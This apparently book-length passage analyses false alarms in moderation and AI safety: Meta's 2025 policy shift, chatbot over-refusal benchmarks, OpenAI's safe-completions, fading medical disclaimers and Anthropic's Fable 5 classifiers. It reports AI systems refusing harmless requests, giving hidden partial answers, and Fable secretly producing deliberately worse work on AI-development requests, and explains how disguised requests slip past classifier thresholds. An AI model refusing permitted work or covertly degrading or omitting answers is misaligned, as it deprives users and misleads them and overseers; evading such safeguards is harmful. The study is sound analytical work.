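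The effect appeared again in a second experiment, in which 1,568 people decided which headlines they would consider sharing. But it disappeared, and even slightly reversed, when some true headlines were marked as verified by fact-checkers. Participants could then see that an unmarked headline might not have been checked.

The implied truth effect does not always appear. Clayton and colleagues found that "disputed" and "rated false" tags did not change how accurate people thought the untagged headlines were. Labelling only some posts still risks the effect, but its size in everyday use is uncertain, partly because both studies asked people to judge headlines in a survey, where they pay more attention to labels than they would while scrolling.

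The same inference could apply to AI labels, though these experiments did not test them. In the earlier example with the narrow label, an image without a label has only about a 1% chance of being generated. But a reader who takes the absence of "AI info" to mean an untouched photograph will be wrong 22% of the time, because 190 photographs retouched with AI also lack a visible label. Moving the notice for edited images into a menu made the visible label more informative but made this mistake more likely.

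### January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and let users write "community notes" on misleading posts, as on X. Meta would replace the full-screen warnings, which had come from its fact-checkers, with much less obtrusive labels, and would stop demoting fact-checked posts. It would also relax its hate-speech rules and require more confidence before its filters removed a post.

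Meta justified the package largely by pointing to its own moderation mistakes. *Meta ends fact-checking program on Facebook and Instagram* (Hammer, 2025) quotes Zuckerberg's complaint of "too many mistakes and too much censorship". In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (2025), Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief of global affairs, estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been wrong. Since Meta was removing millions of posts a day, even the lower figure would mean hundreds of thousands of mistakes a day. Kaplan objected to the fact-checkers for a different reason, arguing that their own biases affected what they chose to check and how. More accurate software couldn't settle that dispute, because it concerns judgement.

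Free-expression groups agreed that mistakes were a serious problem. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, said that Meta's changes closely matched its recommendations and would leave fewer opportunities for false positives in automatic flagging. The digital-rights group EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused errors, and cited reports that Meta had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content by mistake. But EFF also described fact-checking as one possible way to respond to misinformation without censorship, and did not treat the mistakes as a reason to end it.

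Critics expected the weaker filters to miss more harmful content. Mantzarlis (2025), in *Let’s fact-check Mark Zuckerberg’s fact-checking announcement*, predicted that less scanning would lead to more harassment. Meta also replaced fact-checking with a milder measure, Community Notes. Platformer's *How Meta’s take on Community Notes misses the mark* quotes Meta as saying that notes would not affect who could see a post or how widely people could share it. A note may still slow a post's spread indirectly, because people interact less with posts that have one, but Meta gave up automatic demotion.

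Politics is the other obvious explanation. *Meta replaces fact-checking with X-style community notes* (Chan, Ortutay and Riccardi, 2025) reports that conservatives had long sought such changes, and that Donald Trump, then president-elect, said they were "probably" a result of his threats against Zuckerberg. *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term* (Isaac and Schleifer, 2025) describes executives working quickly after the election to repair relations with conservatives. Trump's remark is weak evidence by itself because he had an interest in claiming credit. But Zuckerberg also called the recent elections a cultural turning point, and the announcement came 13 days before the inauguration.

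The parts of the package probably had different causes. Politics explains the end of fact-checking better than false alarms do. Meta at first ended the programme only in the United States, though fact-checkers in other countries presumably made mistakes too, and it did not support the decision with figures on how often fact-checkers were wrong. It could also have kept the fact-checkers and used a less obtrusive notice, as it did in 2017. False alarms better explain why Meta raised the threshold for its filters, because it estimated how often its removals were wrong and the threshold affects that error rate. The timing still suggests that politics affected when Meta acted on a problem it had known about for years.

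### Fewer mistakes and more harmful posts

Meta published early results for the first quarter of 2025. The company said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. On Facebook, violent and graphic content rose from 6–7 of every 10,000 views to about 9, and bullying and harassment rose from 6–7 to 7–8.

The increases were small in absolute terms, but violent content rose by about a third or more. Meta attributed that rise partly to people sharing more violent content and partly to its own work on reducing mistakes. It attributed the rise in bullying to a spike in sharing in March. These figures are averages over all users, and someone being harassed will see far more than the average.

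Meta could halve its mistaken removals without making its filters more accurate, by removing fewer posts. Suppose that it used to remove 1,000 posts, of which 150 were harmless, a share in the middle of Kaplan's range. Removing half as many posts of every kind would cut the mistakes to 75, but it would also leave up 425 harmful posts that Meta used to remove. If Meta instead raised the share of removals that were correct to 91%, the figure it later reported for Facebook, 75 mistakes would correspond to about 833 removals, and only about 92 of those harmful posts would stay up.

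The second calculation is closer to what Meta has reported, though it combines an estimate from 2024, a US figure from 2025 and a precision from 2026, which Meta may not have measured in the same way. On those numbers, Meta avoided 75 wrongful removals but left up about 92 harmful posts. That result is easy to defend if the 92 posts were mostly crude insults, but much harder to defend if they included threats that somebody later carried out.

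## Chatbot refusals and disclaimers: from flat refusal to partial answers

A chatbot writes its own responses, whereas a social network intervenes on posts that other people wrote, so a chatbot's deployer has more ways to soften an intervention. The chatbot can refuse flatly, refuse and explain why, answer only in general terms, or answer in full and add a caution. The model learns these behaviours in training, separately from any classifier that a company runs alongside it.

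Researchers call it over-refusal when a model refuses a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. The standard example is "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a program written in Python. Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, replied that it could not advise on how to harm "any living being, including a Python process" (quoted in Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*).

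### How safety training produces over-refusal

Developers commonly teach a model to refuse by training it on a mix of harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. The training data doesn't mark which part of a harmful request made it harmful, so the model can come to associate refusal with any of the wording, including phrases that also appear in harmless requests.

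In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) use the term "refusal trigger" for harmless wording that a model learns to refuse. One example is a request for help making a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as customers. Only the deception is harmful, but a model trained to refuse this request may also learn to refuse "create a video" or even "Can you help me".

To test the idea, they used another model to remove the harmful intent from the training requests and keep the rest. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open it and retrieve them legally. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 initially refused 3.6% of these harmless requests. After training only on harmful requests and refusals, it refused all of them. When ordinary examples carried most of the weight in training, it still refused 71%. After they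 reworded the harmless requests to look less like the harmful ones, it refused 45%.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, give a mathematical account of the same problem. Training a model to refuse a harmful prompt x also changes its response to another prompt x′, roughly in this proportion:

change in P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how similarly the two prompts act on the model's parameters. If K is large, training the model on one prompt also changes how it responds to the other. Lu and colleagues found that K stayed high between harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes throughout training, so the models learned to refuse both. By the time two of their models refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, they also refused more than 20% of the lookalikes.

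Words for groups of people can also trigger false alarms, even when the training was presumably meant to protect those groups. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B, a later Meta model, refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. An earlier version refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, because the response might seem discriminatory.

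The wording of refusals in training data also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. Safety datasets often begin every refusal with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", followed by a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on both parts and another on only the reasons. On a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the copy trained on both parts answered 39% and the copy trained on only the reasons answered 71%. Both copies complied with 2% of harmful requests on one test, but on another, removing the stock sentence raised compliance from 2% to 6%. Kim and Kim conclude that the stock sentence encourages a model to rely on superficial cues. When the reasons named the specific action requested, the model answered 80% of the harmless requests.

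On the less favourable of the two harmful tests, the model with the stock sentence refused 98% of harmful requests and 61% of harmless ones, which gives a refusal a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. The model without it refused 94% and 29%, a ratio of about 3.2. The second model's refusals therefore separated harmful from harmless requests better, though it refused slightly fewer of the harmful ones.

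Xue and colleagues tried a different remedy, training the model to answer harmless versions of the harmful requests. Training on just 248 of these matched examples worked much better than training on about 22,000 general ones. The retrained Llama 3 refused 96% of a set of school maths problems with the general examples and 1% with the matched ones. But the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one test rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, which is still far below the 86% before any safety training. Most deployers would probably accept that trade-off for an ordinary chatbot, though a deployer worried about pathogens might not.

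### Testing for false refusals

Early safety tests mostly used harmful prompts, and a model that refused everything would score perfectly on those. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 safe prompts that a sensible model should answer. They include figures of speech ("killing time at the airport"), safe targets ("What's the best way to gut a fish?") and questions about video games, history and fictional characters. Another 200 prompts are unsafe counterparts, often differing by only a few words, and are used to identify models that answer everything.

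The results below count only full refusals. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message.

| Model | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% |
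| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% |

These tests influenced two deployers in opposite directions. The Llama 2 team removed the original system prompt after an early version of the results and other criticism, a well-documented case of false alarms leading a deployer to weaken an intervention. The removal barely reduced refusals of unsafe prompts on this test. Full refusals fell from 199 to 195 out of 200, and the model partly refused the other five. Röttger and colleagues also told the French company Mistral that its model complied with most unsafe prompts. Mistral soon created the version with a safety prompt, which refused far more unsafe prompts but also 12 times as many safe ones.

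GPT-4 separated safe from unsafe prompts better than Llama 2 did without its system prompt. It refused the same share of unsafe prompts but fewer than half as many safe ones. Most of its false refusals concerned private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. Röttger and colleagues suggest that OpenAI might reasonably accept such errors to protect real people's privacy.

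XSTest's prompts are short and blunt, and by 2024 leading models could answer nearly all the safe ones. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of test prompts. One model wrote harmful prompts and rewrote them as safe ones, and three other models discarded any rewrite that most of them judged harmful. This produced 80,000 safe prompts, including a hard set of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. Another 600 toxic prompts test whether a model refuses requests that are actually harmful.

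A model's refusal rate on the hard set is a poor guide to how often it refuses in everyday use. Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of the hard prompts, but only because the set consists of prompts that models tend to refuse. Cui and colleagues note that random samples of ordinary prompts produce very few refusals. They also estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the panel are actually harmful. The share could be higher in the hard set, since models refuse harmful prompts more often than safe ones. Some refusals counted as false alarms may therefore be correct.

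The hard set is still useful for comparing versions of one model. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57.4% of the hard prompts in its March 2023 version, 38.4% in June and 12.7% in January 2024. But the January version refused only 62% of toxic prompts, and Cui and colleagues conclude that the improvement seems to have come with a loss of safety. The GPT-4 models had similarly few false refusals and were much safer. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro refused 9.7% of the hard prompts, while Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 88% and was significantly safer. So there was no general drift towards fewer refusals, though the figures don't show why either company changed its models.

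### Refusals and harmful answers in 21 models

If refusing more always made a model safer, a user could at least take an irritating refusal as a sign of good protection. Al Hasan and Biswas checked this in 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They measured over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts that a model refused, and harmful compliance, the share of toxic prompts that received an unsafe answer. Four of the models had these results on OR-Bench:

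| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Llama and DeepSeek fit the familiar trade-off, but Qwen and Airavata do not. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, made few errors of either kind. Airavata, an Indian model, refused two in five harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to more than one in ten toxic ones. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two errors was practically zero (−0.03), whereas a strict trade-off would have made it strongly negative.

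Cui and colleagues had reported an apparently opposite pattern among 32 models, where those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones (rank correlation 0.89). However, they counted refusals of toxic prompts, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe answers. A model can respond safely to a toxic prompt without refusing, for instance by correcting a false premise. The 2026 audit also covered only open-weight models, many of them small.

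The correlation of −0.03 also depends heavily on one model, Airavata. Recalculating it from the OR-Bench results for 19 of the 21 models gives −0.02 with Airavata included and about −0.4 without it. The harm scores are also uncertain, because the two models Al Hasan and Biswas used as judges gave harmful-compliance scores that correlated at only 0.36, compared with 0.99 for over-refusal. The audit is good evidence that some models do badly or well on both measures, but weaker evidence that the two errors are unrelated.

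Even if the correlation were exactly zero, reducing a model's refusals could still make it comply with more harmful requests. Each model has its own ROC curve, the set of trade-offs available to it at different thresholds. Qwen appears to be on a better curve than Llama-3-8B because it makes fewer errors of both kinds. If Meta simply made Llama refuse less, Llama would move along its own curve and probably comply with more harmful requests. It would need better training to match Qwen.

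Experiments on single models show this tradeoff. Cui and colleagues added a system prompt asking models to be both helpful and safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo then refused about 35 percentage points more toxic prompts, but also about 55 points more safe ones. The tradeoff was much milder for Mistral Large, which refused about 20 points more toxic prompts and about 10 points more safe ones.

A refusal rate by itself is therefore a poor measure of safety. *RefusalBench* (2026) makes the same criticism of rankings based on refusals of biological research prompts. It covers 19 models, including recent commercial ones such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. One group of its prompts asks for routine bioinformatics scripts, which a well-calibrated model should almost never refuse. Refusing these prompts would suggest that a model is reacting to biology in general.

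### OpenAI's safe-completions

The methods described so far try to improve the decision about whether to refuse. In August 2025, with GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a method that gives the model more options than refusing or complying. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with having only those two options by comparing two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the one that sounded like an engineering exercise and flatly refused the one that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". The information was equally dangerous, but o3 had learned to judge the apparent intent of the request.

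Safe-completion training judges the response instead. In the first stage, the model learns from examples of three kinds of response:

- a direct answer to a harmless request
- a safe-completion, which gives general guidance without practical detail when a topic is restricted but not forbidden
- a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives, when even a partial answer would be unsafe

In the second stage, the model produces responses and receives a reward for each. One automated grader gives a safety score s from 0 to 1, and another gives a helpfulness score h from 0 to 1. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal clearly and offering safe alternatives. The reward r is the product of the two scores:

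r = h × s

The following scores are invented, but they show what the formula encourages when somebody asks for dangerous details:

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| General explanation and safe alternatives | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The same, with one detail that is slightly too specific | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

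The flat refusal would have received full reward under refusal training, but here it receives almost none. Complete instructions receive none, however useful they are, because their safety score is zero. The last row is more worrying because multiplying the scores lets extra helpfulness make up for a mild violation, so the method relies on the safety grader to penalise small excesses heavily enough.

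OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour at the same time. Under the old policy, the model had to refuse anything that too closely resembled a request for advice on wrongdoing. Under the August 2025 policy, it should consider whether its response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. It can answer a question about how car thieves operate with a broad overview of well-known methods, but not with instructions. If the user states a clear intent to do harm, the model should refuse to give even general information it would otherwise provide.

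Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts drawn from ChatGPT. The most informative comparison was between two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer than the other model on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on harmless and malicious ones. Its safe responses were slightly more helpful on harmless and dual-use prompts. On malicious prompts, they scored on average more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

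Part of that last increase follows from how the scale works. Responses with no value, such as flat refusals, got the lowest score, while those offering safety education or suitable alternatives scored higher. A model that stops refusing flatly will therefore score better even if nobody wanted the alternatives. Human reviewers provide a separate check because they judged responses to about 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied.

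The remaining mistakes were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe responses from GPT-5's reasoning version carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. The two models differed in many ways besides safety training, but the controlled comparison showed a similar shift towards milder mistakes across the wider set of prompts.

### A diluted refusal or a better one?

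Safe-completion training replaces some flat refusals with partial answers, which are milder, but it also replaces some full answers with partial ones. For example, o3 fully answered the fireworks request, while GPT-5 withheld the technical details. The change resembles moving spam to a junk folder instead of deleting it, where the milder action made it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. In the controlled comparison, safety improved on dual-use prompts and did not clearly fall elsewhere, so OpenAI's evidence suggests that the method does more than dilute refusals.

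It is less obviously better for a harmless user who needs the details. A licensed fireworks technician would have got an answer from o3, but GPT-5 suggests consulting the manufacturer. That is still a false alarm, though it does less harm than a bare refusal. The helpfulness results don't reflect this harm, because Yuan and colleagues averaged helpfulness only over responses that the grader had judged safe. A detailed answer that helped the technician would count as unsafe and be excluded from the average.

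The technician at least learns that something is missing. In the reply reproduced in OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a summary for general readers, GPT-5 first says that it can't help with "detailed, actionable instructions" and lists the kinds of detail it is leaving out. The training also rewards transparent refusals. But a safe-completion, as Yuan and colleagues define it, only has to stay general and within the safety limits. A broad overview of car theft could qualify without telling the reader that details were withheld.

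Users may even prefer not to be told. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to rate eight chatbot responses each, 3,840 in all. Participants imagined a harmless or malicious reason for each question and then saw one of five kinds of response:

| Response | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declined without a reason |
| Explained refusal | Declined and gave a reason |
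| Redirection | Declined and offered related information |
| Partial compliance | Gave a deliberately vague or incomplete answer without saying so |
| Full compliance | Answered completely |

Participants liked full compliance best, even when their imagined motive was malicious, and partial compliance came second. Compared with a full answer, partial compliance lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency and willingness to use the chatbot again by less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Participants apparently found it more transparent than a direct refusal even though it hides the refusal, and Zheng and colleagues describe it as creating an "illusion of compliance".

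Those ratings are poor evidence that hidden omissions are good for users. The participants had no real need for the information and did not have to act on an incomplete answer. For example, a carer might ask which two medicines are dangerous together and receive only general advice about reading labels. A plain refusal would send the carer to a pharmacist, but the vague answer could suggest that there is nothing more to know. The experiment also didn't include a partial answer that openly said what it left out. Such an answer would be the fairest comparison with GPT-5's reply about fireworks, and it might be almost as popular as partial compliance without deceiving users.

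Zheng and colleagues examined nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that they rarely gave hidden partial answers on their own. Most declined more openly. Automated graders like those developers use in training often ranked partial compliance lowest, and several ranked direct refusal highest for malicious requests. A company that instead trained its models on users' ratings would have a reason to make refusals less visible, or to stop refusing.

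Hidden partial answers would also conceal false alarms from the deployer. People complain about refusals, but they can't complain about omissions they don't notice. Some tests would also miss these omissions. On their full set of 80,000 prompts, Cui and colleagues identified refusals by searching responses for typical phrases, which a vague answer doesn't contain. On such a test, a model could seem to have stopped refusing harmless requests when it was still withholding information without saying so. Kim and Kim avoided this problem by having their judge count overly cautious and partly refusing answers separately from real compliance.

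### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

A disclaimer is milder still, because the user gets the whole answer along with a reminder that a chatbot is not a doctor. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often models include one. In early 2025 they put 500 medical questions to models released from 2022 onwards, three times each, and grouped the results by release year:

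| Release year | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The decline is large but less smooth than it looks in the table. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, accounts for most of the 2024 average. In 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included disclaimers, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet included them in about 2% of their answers.

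Sharma and colleagues also showed models 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin conditions, and reported that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which still gave disclaimers for 69% of chest X-rays and more than a quarter of the other images. A simple average of the four models from 2025 would be about 10%.

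The study counted as disclaimers only statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so it did not count "I suggest you consult your physician". A model that replaced the first kind of statement with the second would appear to have dropped its disclaimers, although advice to see a doctor may be more useful to a patient than a reminder that the chatbot is not a doctor.

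### Were the disclaimers informative?

A disclaimer under every medical answer would be as uninformative as the small print under every chatbot answer. The older disclaimers were more selective, but not clearly according to danger. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where a mistake could poison someone.

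Disclaimers on images followed risk a little better. GPT-4 Turbo gave one for 34% of mammograms overall and for 52% of those in the most suspicious category. Each of the five categories had 100 images, so the average for the other four was about 29.5%. A disclaimer was therefore about 1.8 times as likely for the most suspicious images as for the rest, and by the clinical rule of thumb a likelihood ratio that low is hardly any evidence. The ratio also measures only how well a disclaimer indicates a suspicious image. A patient would want to know whether the model's interpretation was likely to be wrong, which is not necessarily more likely when the image is suspicious.

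Sharma and colleagues recommend putting a disclaimer on every medical answer and adapting it to the severity of the case. If every answer had a disclaimer, patients would learn nothing from its presence. They could still learn something from the wording, if they noticed the difference between an ordinary reminder and an urgent one. The study didn't test whether they would, or whether disclaimers change what patients do at all, so it can't show how much protection was lost as disclaimers disappeared.

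The study also can't show why the disclaimers disappeared. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that companies do not publish enough about their models to link the decline to particular design changes. They suggest that developers may have favoured fluent and engaging conversation. Models that interpreted the images more accurately also gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Developers might have decided that better models needed fewer warnings, but newer models could also have become more accurate and less cautious for separate reasons.

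False alarms may have led companies to drop the reminders, if users complained about seeing them on good answers, but the study doesn't confirm this. "I am not a doctor" is always true when a chatbot says it, so users would have been objecting more to repetition than to error. The companies may also have moved the reminders elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues accessed the models through the APIs that programmers use, which bypass the chat window and any small print under it. They call for a comparison of the two routes, which could show whether the warnings disappeared or only moved somewhere less visible.

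## Safety classifiers around AI models: broad blocks, fallback and retraining

Besides training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, a company can run safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check the main model's inputs and outputs and can block either. The company can retrain a classifier without retraining the main model, so it can respond to false alarms within weeks. Anthropic did so several times in 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which it released with unusually broad classifiers.

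### How a classifier works

Anthropic first writes a "constitution" for the classifier, a set of rules about which content to allow and which to block. It then produces training examples that follow the rules and trains the classifier on them. The classifier checks each request before the main model answers and can cut off an answer partway through. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and the model's memory. A user can therefore trigger a block with text they never typed, such as a paragraph about viruses in an attached report.

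The classifiers are only one layer of protection. Anthropic also trains the model to decline dangerous requests and reviews past use for patterns of misuse.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) divides cybersecurity requests into benign, ambiguous and clearly harmful ones. A request to find security flaws in a program is ambiguous, because it could come from an attacker or from the program's owner, while a request to build a chain of attacks is clearly harmful. The classifiers block ambiguous and harmful requests, along with some that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic calls this last set the safety margin.

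The margin exists partly because classifiers make mistakes. Some harmful requests look almost harmless, and a classifier that blocks only what looks dangerous will miss them. The margin also helps when people disguise their requests to get past the classifier. Suppose the classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and harmful ones score 60 or more without a disguise. A disguise that lowers the score by 10 points would bring a harmful request from 65 down to 55. The classifier would let it through with a threshold of 60 but still block it with a threshold of 40. The disguise would get a request that should have scored 45 past the lower threshold, but that request is probably harmless.

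Most false alarms are accidents, but a deployer decides in advance to accept those that fall within the safety margin. The margin's size depends on how accurate the classifier is, because a more accurate one needs less room for error, and on how harmful a miss would be. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch and expected the false alarms to frustrate users.

### Fallback to a weaker model

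When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 in one of Anthropic's apps, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead. The user sees a notice about the switch and a label on the answer with the name of the model that wrote it.

Fallback works because the danger comes mainly from abilities that weaker models than Fable lack. An answer from Opus gives a would-be attacker much less of that extra ability, while a student with a harmless question still gets a good answer. Since fallback harms harmless users less than a refusal does and gives up little protection, the rule for spam filters justifies a lower threshold. Suppose refusing a harmless request does 1% as much harm as answering a harmful one. Refusal is then worthwhile if the chance that a request is harmful is above about 1%. If fallback does only a fifth as much harm to the harmless user as refusal and still prevents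 95% of the harm from harmful requests, it is worthwhile above about 0.2%.

After a fallback, the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back, and switching back may trigger the classifier again because the flagged request is still part of the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation so that they can reword it. Programmers who use Fable through the API have to set up the fallback themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the API otherwise blocks the request and returns a reason, so a false alarm that would be a mild inconvenience in the app becomes a refusal in their software.

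### The launch in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners. Fable's visible classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one).

Classifiers on earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it no longer trusted such a narrow block because well-resourced groups might seek help with very risky research and because models had become better at real scientific work. Mythos 5, for example, could predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore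 blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable. It says the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

Fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. This is an average over all users, most of whom presumably never asked about biology or computer security, so the rate may have been higher among those who did. Most of the fallbacks could have been false alarms, because harmful sessions are presumably much rarer than fallbacks.

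Users quickly complained about false alarms. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, who wrote that Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Another security specialist, Matt Suiche, said that asking it to "write secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch". These are individual reports, but Anthropic had predicted such false alarms, and outside testers soon measured how often the classifiers triggered.

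### What the testers found

*Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects results from organisations that tried to test Fable 5 in June. The share of prompts that Fable refused or passed to Opus varied enormously with the subject:

| Test | Refused or passed to Opus |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a set of ten tests | about 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, difficult questions in many subjects | 9% |
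| Agents' Last Exam, long practical tasks | about 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

Vals AI, which compares models on public and private tests, also scored Fable in two ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% when Opus's answers to the flagged questions counted and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. Its rank fell from second to 94th. Opus correctly answered the flagged questions that make up this gap of almost 38 points, so the classifiers must have flagged at least that share of the test. Developers routinely use these exam questions to compare models, so nearly all of the flags were probably false alarms.

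The higher score roughly shows what a user would get in Anthropic's app, and the lower one what a programmer would get through the API without setting up fallback. Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A company that watched the overall index would conclude that the classifiers barely affected its customers, even though a scientist would find the model close to useless without fallback.

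On Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards switched to Opus, sometimes halfway through. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't exactly measure the effect of fallback on the pass rate. The testers had to search the logs to find out which model did the work, because Claude Code recorded the switch there and not in the answer.

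### Limits that users could not see

Fable 5 had another restriction, on work that could speed up frontier AI development, such as designing chips or building the systems that train large models. Anthropic worried that Fable could help other developers build powerful AI without adequate safeguards. For these requests, Fable gave a worse answer than it could have, without telling the user, instead of switching to Opus.

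*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by Mowshowitz, quotes the original system card, the document in which Anthropic describes a new model and its tests. The methods used for the hidden limits included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic estimated that these methods would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The estimate covers only the hidden limits, so it doesn't conflict with the figure of under 5% of sessions for the visible classifiers. Anthropic's revised card, from 11 June, describes the restriction but doesn't estimate how much traffic it affects.

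*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the fierce reaction began within hours and that Anthropic had apologised by the next day. The company made the limits visible and sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as it did with flagged requests about biology.

Anthropic explained its original choice in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. According to the statement, a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic could target an invisible one more narrowly and launch it quickly "with very few false positives". This reasoning is sound but incomplete. Somebody who sees a block knows that the request failed and can reword it until it gets through. A visible classifier therefore needs a safety margin,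 blocking more broadly to catch reworded requests, and this causes false alarms. Somebody who gets a mediocre answer can't easily tell whether the classifier caught the request or the model did badly, so an invisible classifier can do without much of that margin.

But each hidden false alarm does more damage. Suppose the hidden version flags 300 requests in a million and a visible one would have to flag 600. The visible version bothers more people, but all of them learn what happened and can rephrase the request, use another model or complain. A harmless researcher caught by the hidden version might spend days looking for an error in code that Fable had deliberately written badly. Hidden false alarms also harm people the classifier never flagged, because anyone who works on AI and gets a poor answer has reason to wonder whether it was deliberate. As with hidden partial answers, nobody could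 report these false alarms, so outsiders could not have checked whether they really were rare.

Complaints in this case pushed Anthropic to make an intervention more visible, which also meant more false alarms. This was the opposite of diluting it, but most of the critics were not complaining about false alarms. Several objected to the secrecy, and others to a leading AI company limiting everyone else's research. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

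The visible version seems to have worked out better than Anthropic feared. Anthropic's help page lists AI development, along with biology and distillation, among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, though it gives no figures. To disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests in these three categories even if a classifier blocks them before the model has written anything. The charge makes probing the safeguards expensive, but harmless users also pay when the classifier blocks them by mistake. Under the fee Takáts proposed for banks, by contrast, the bank that raised the alarm would pay.

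### One miss and a stricter cyber classifier

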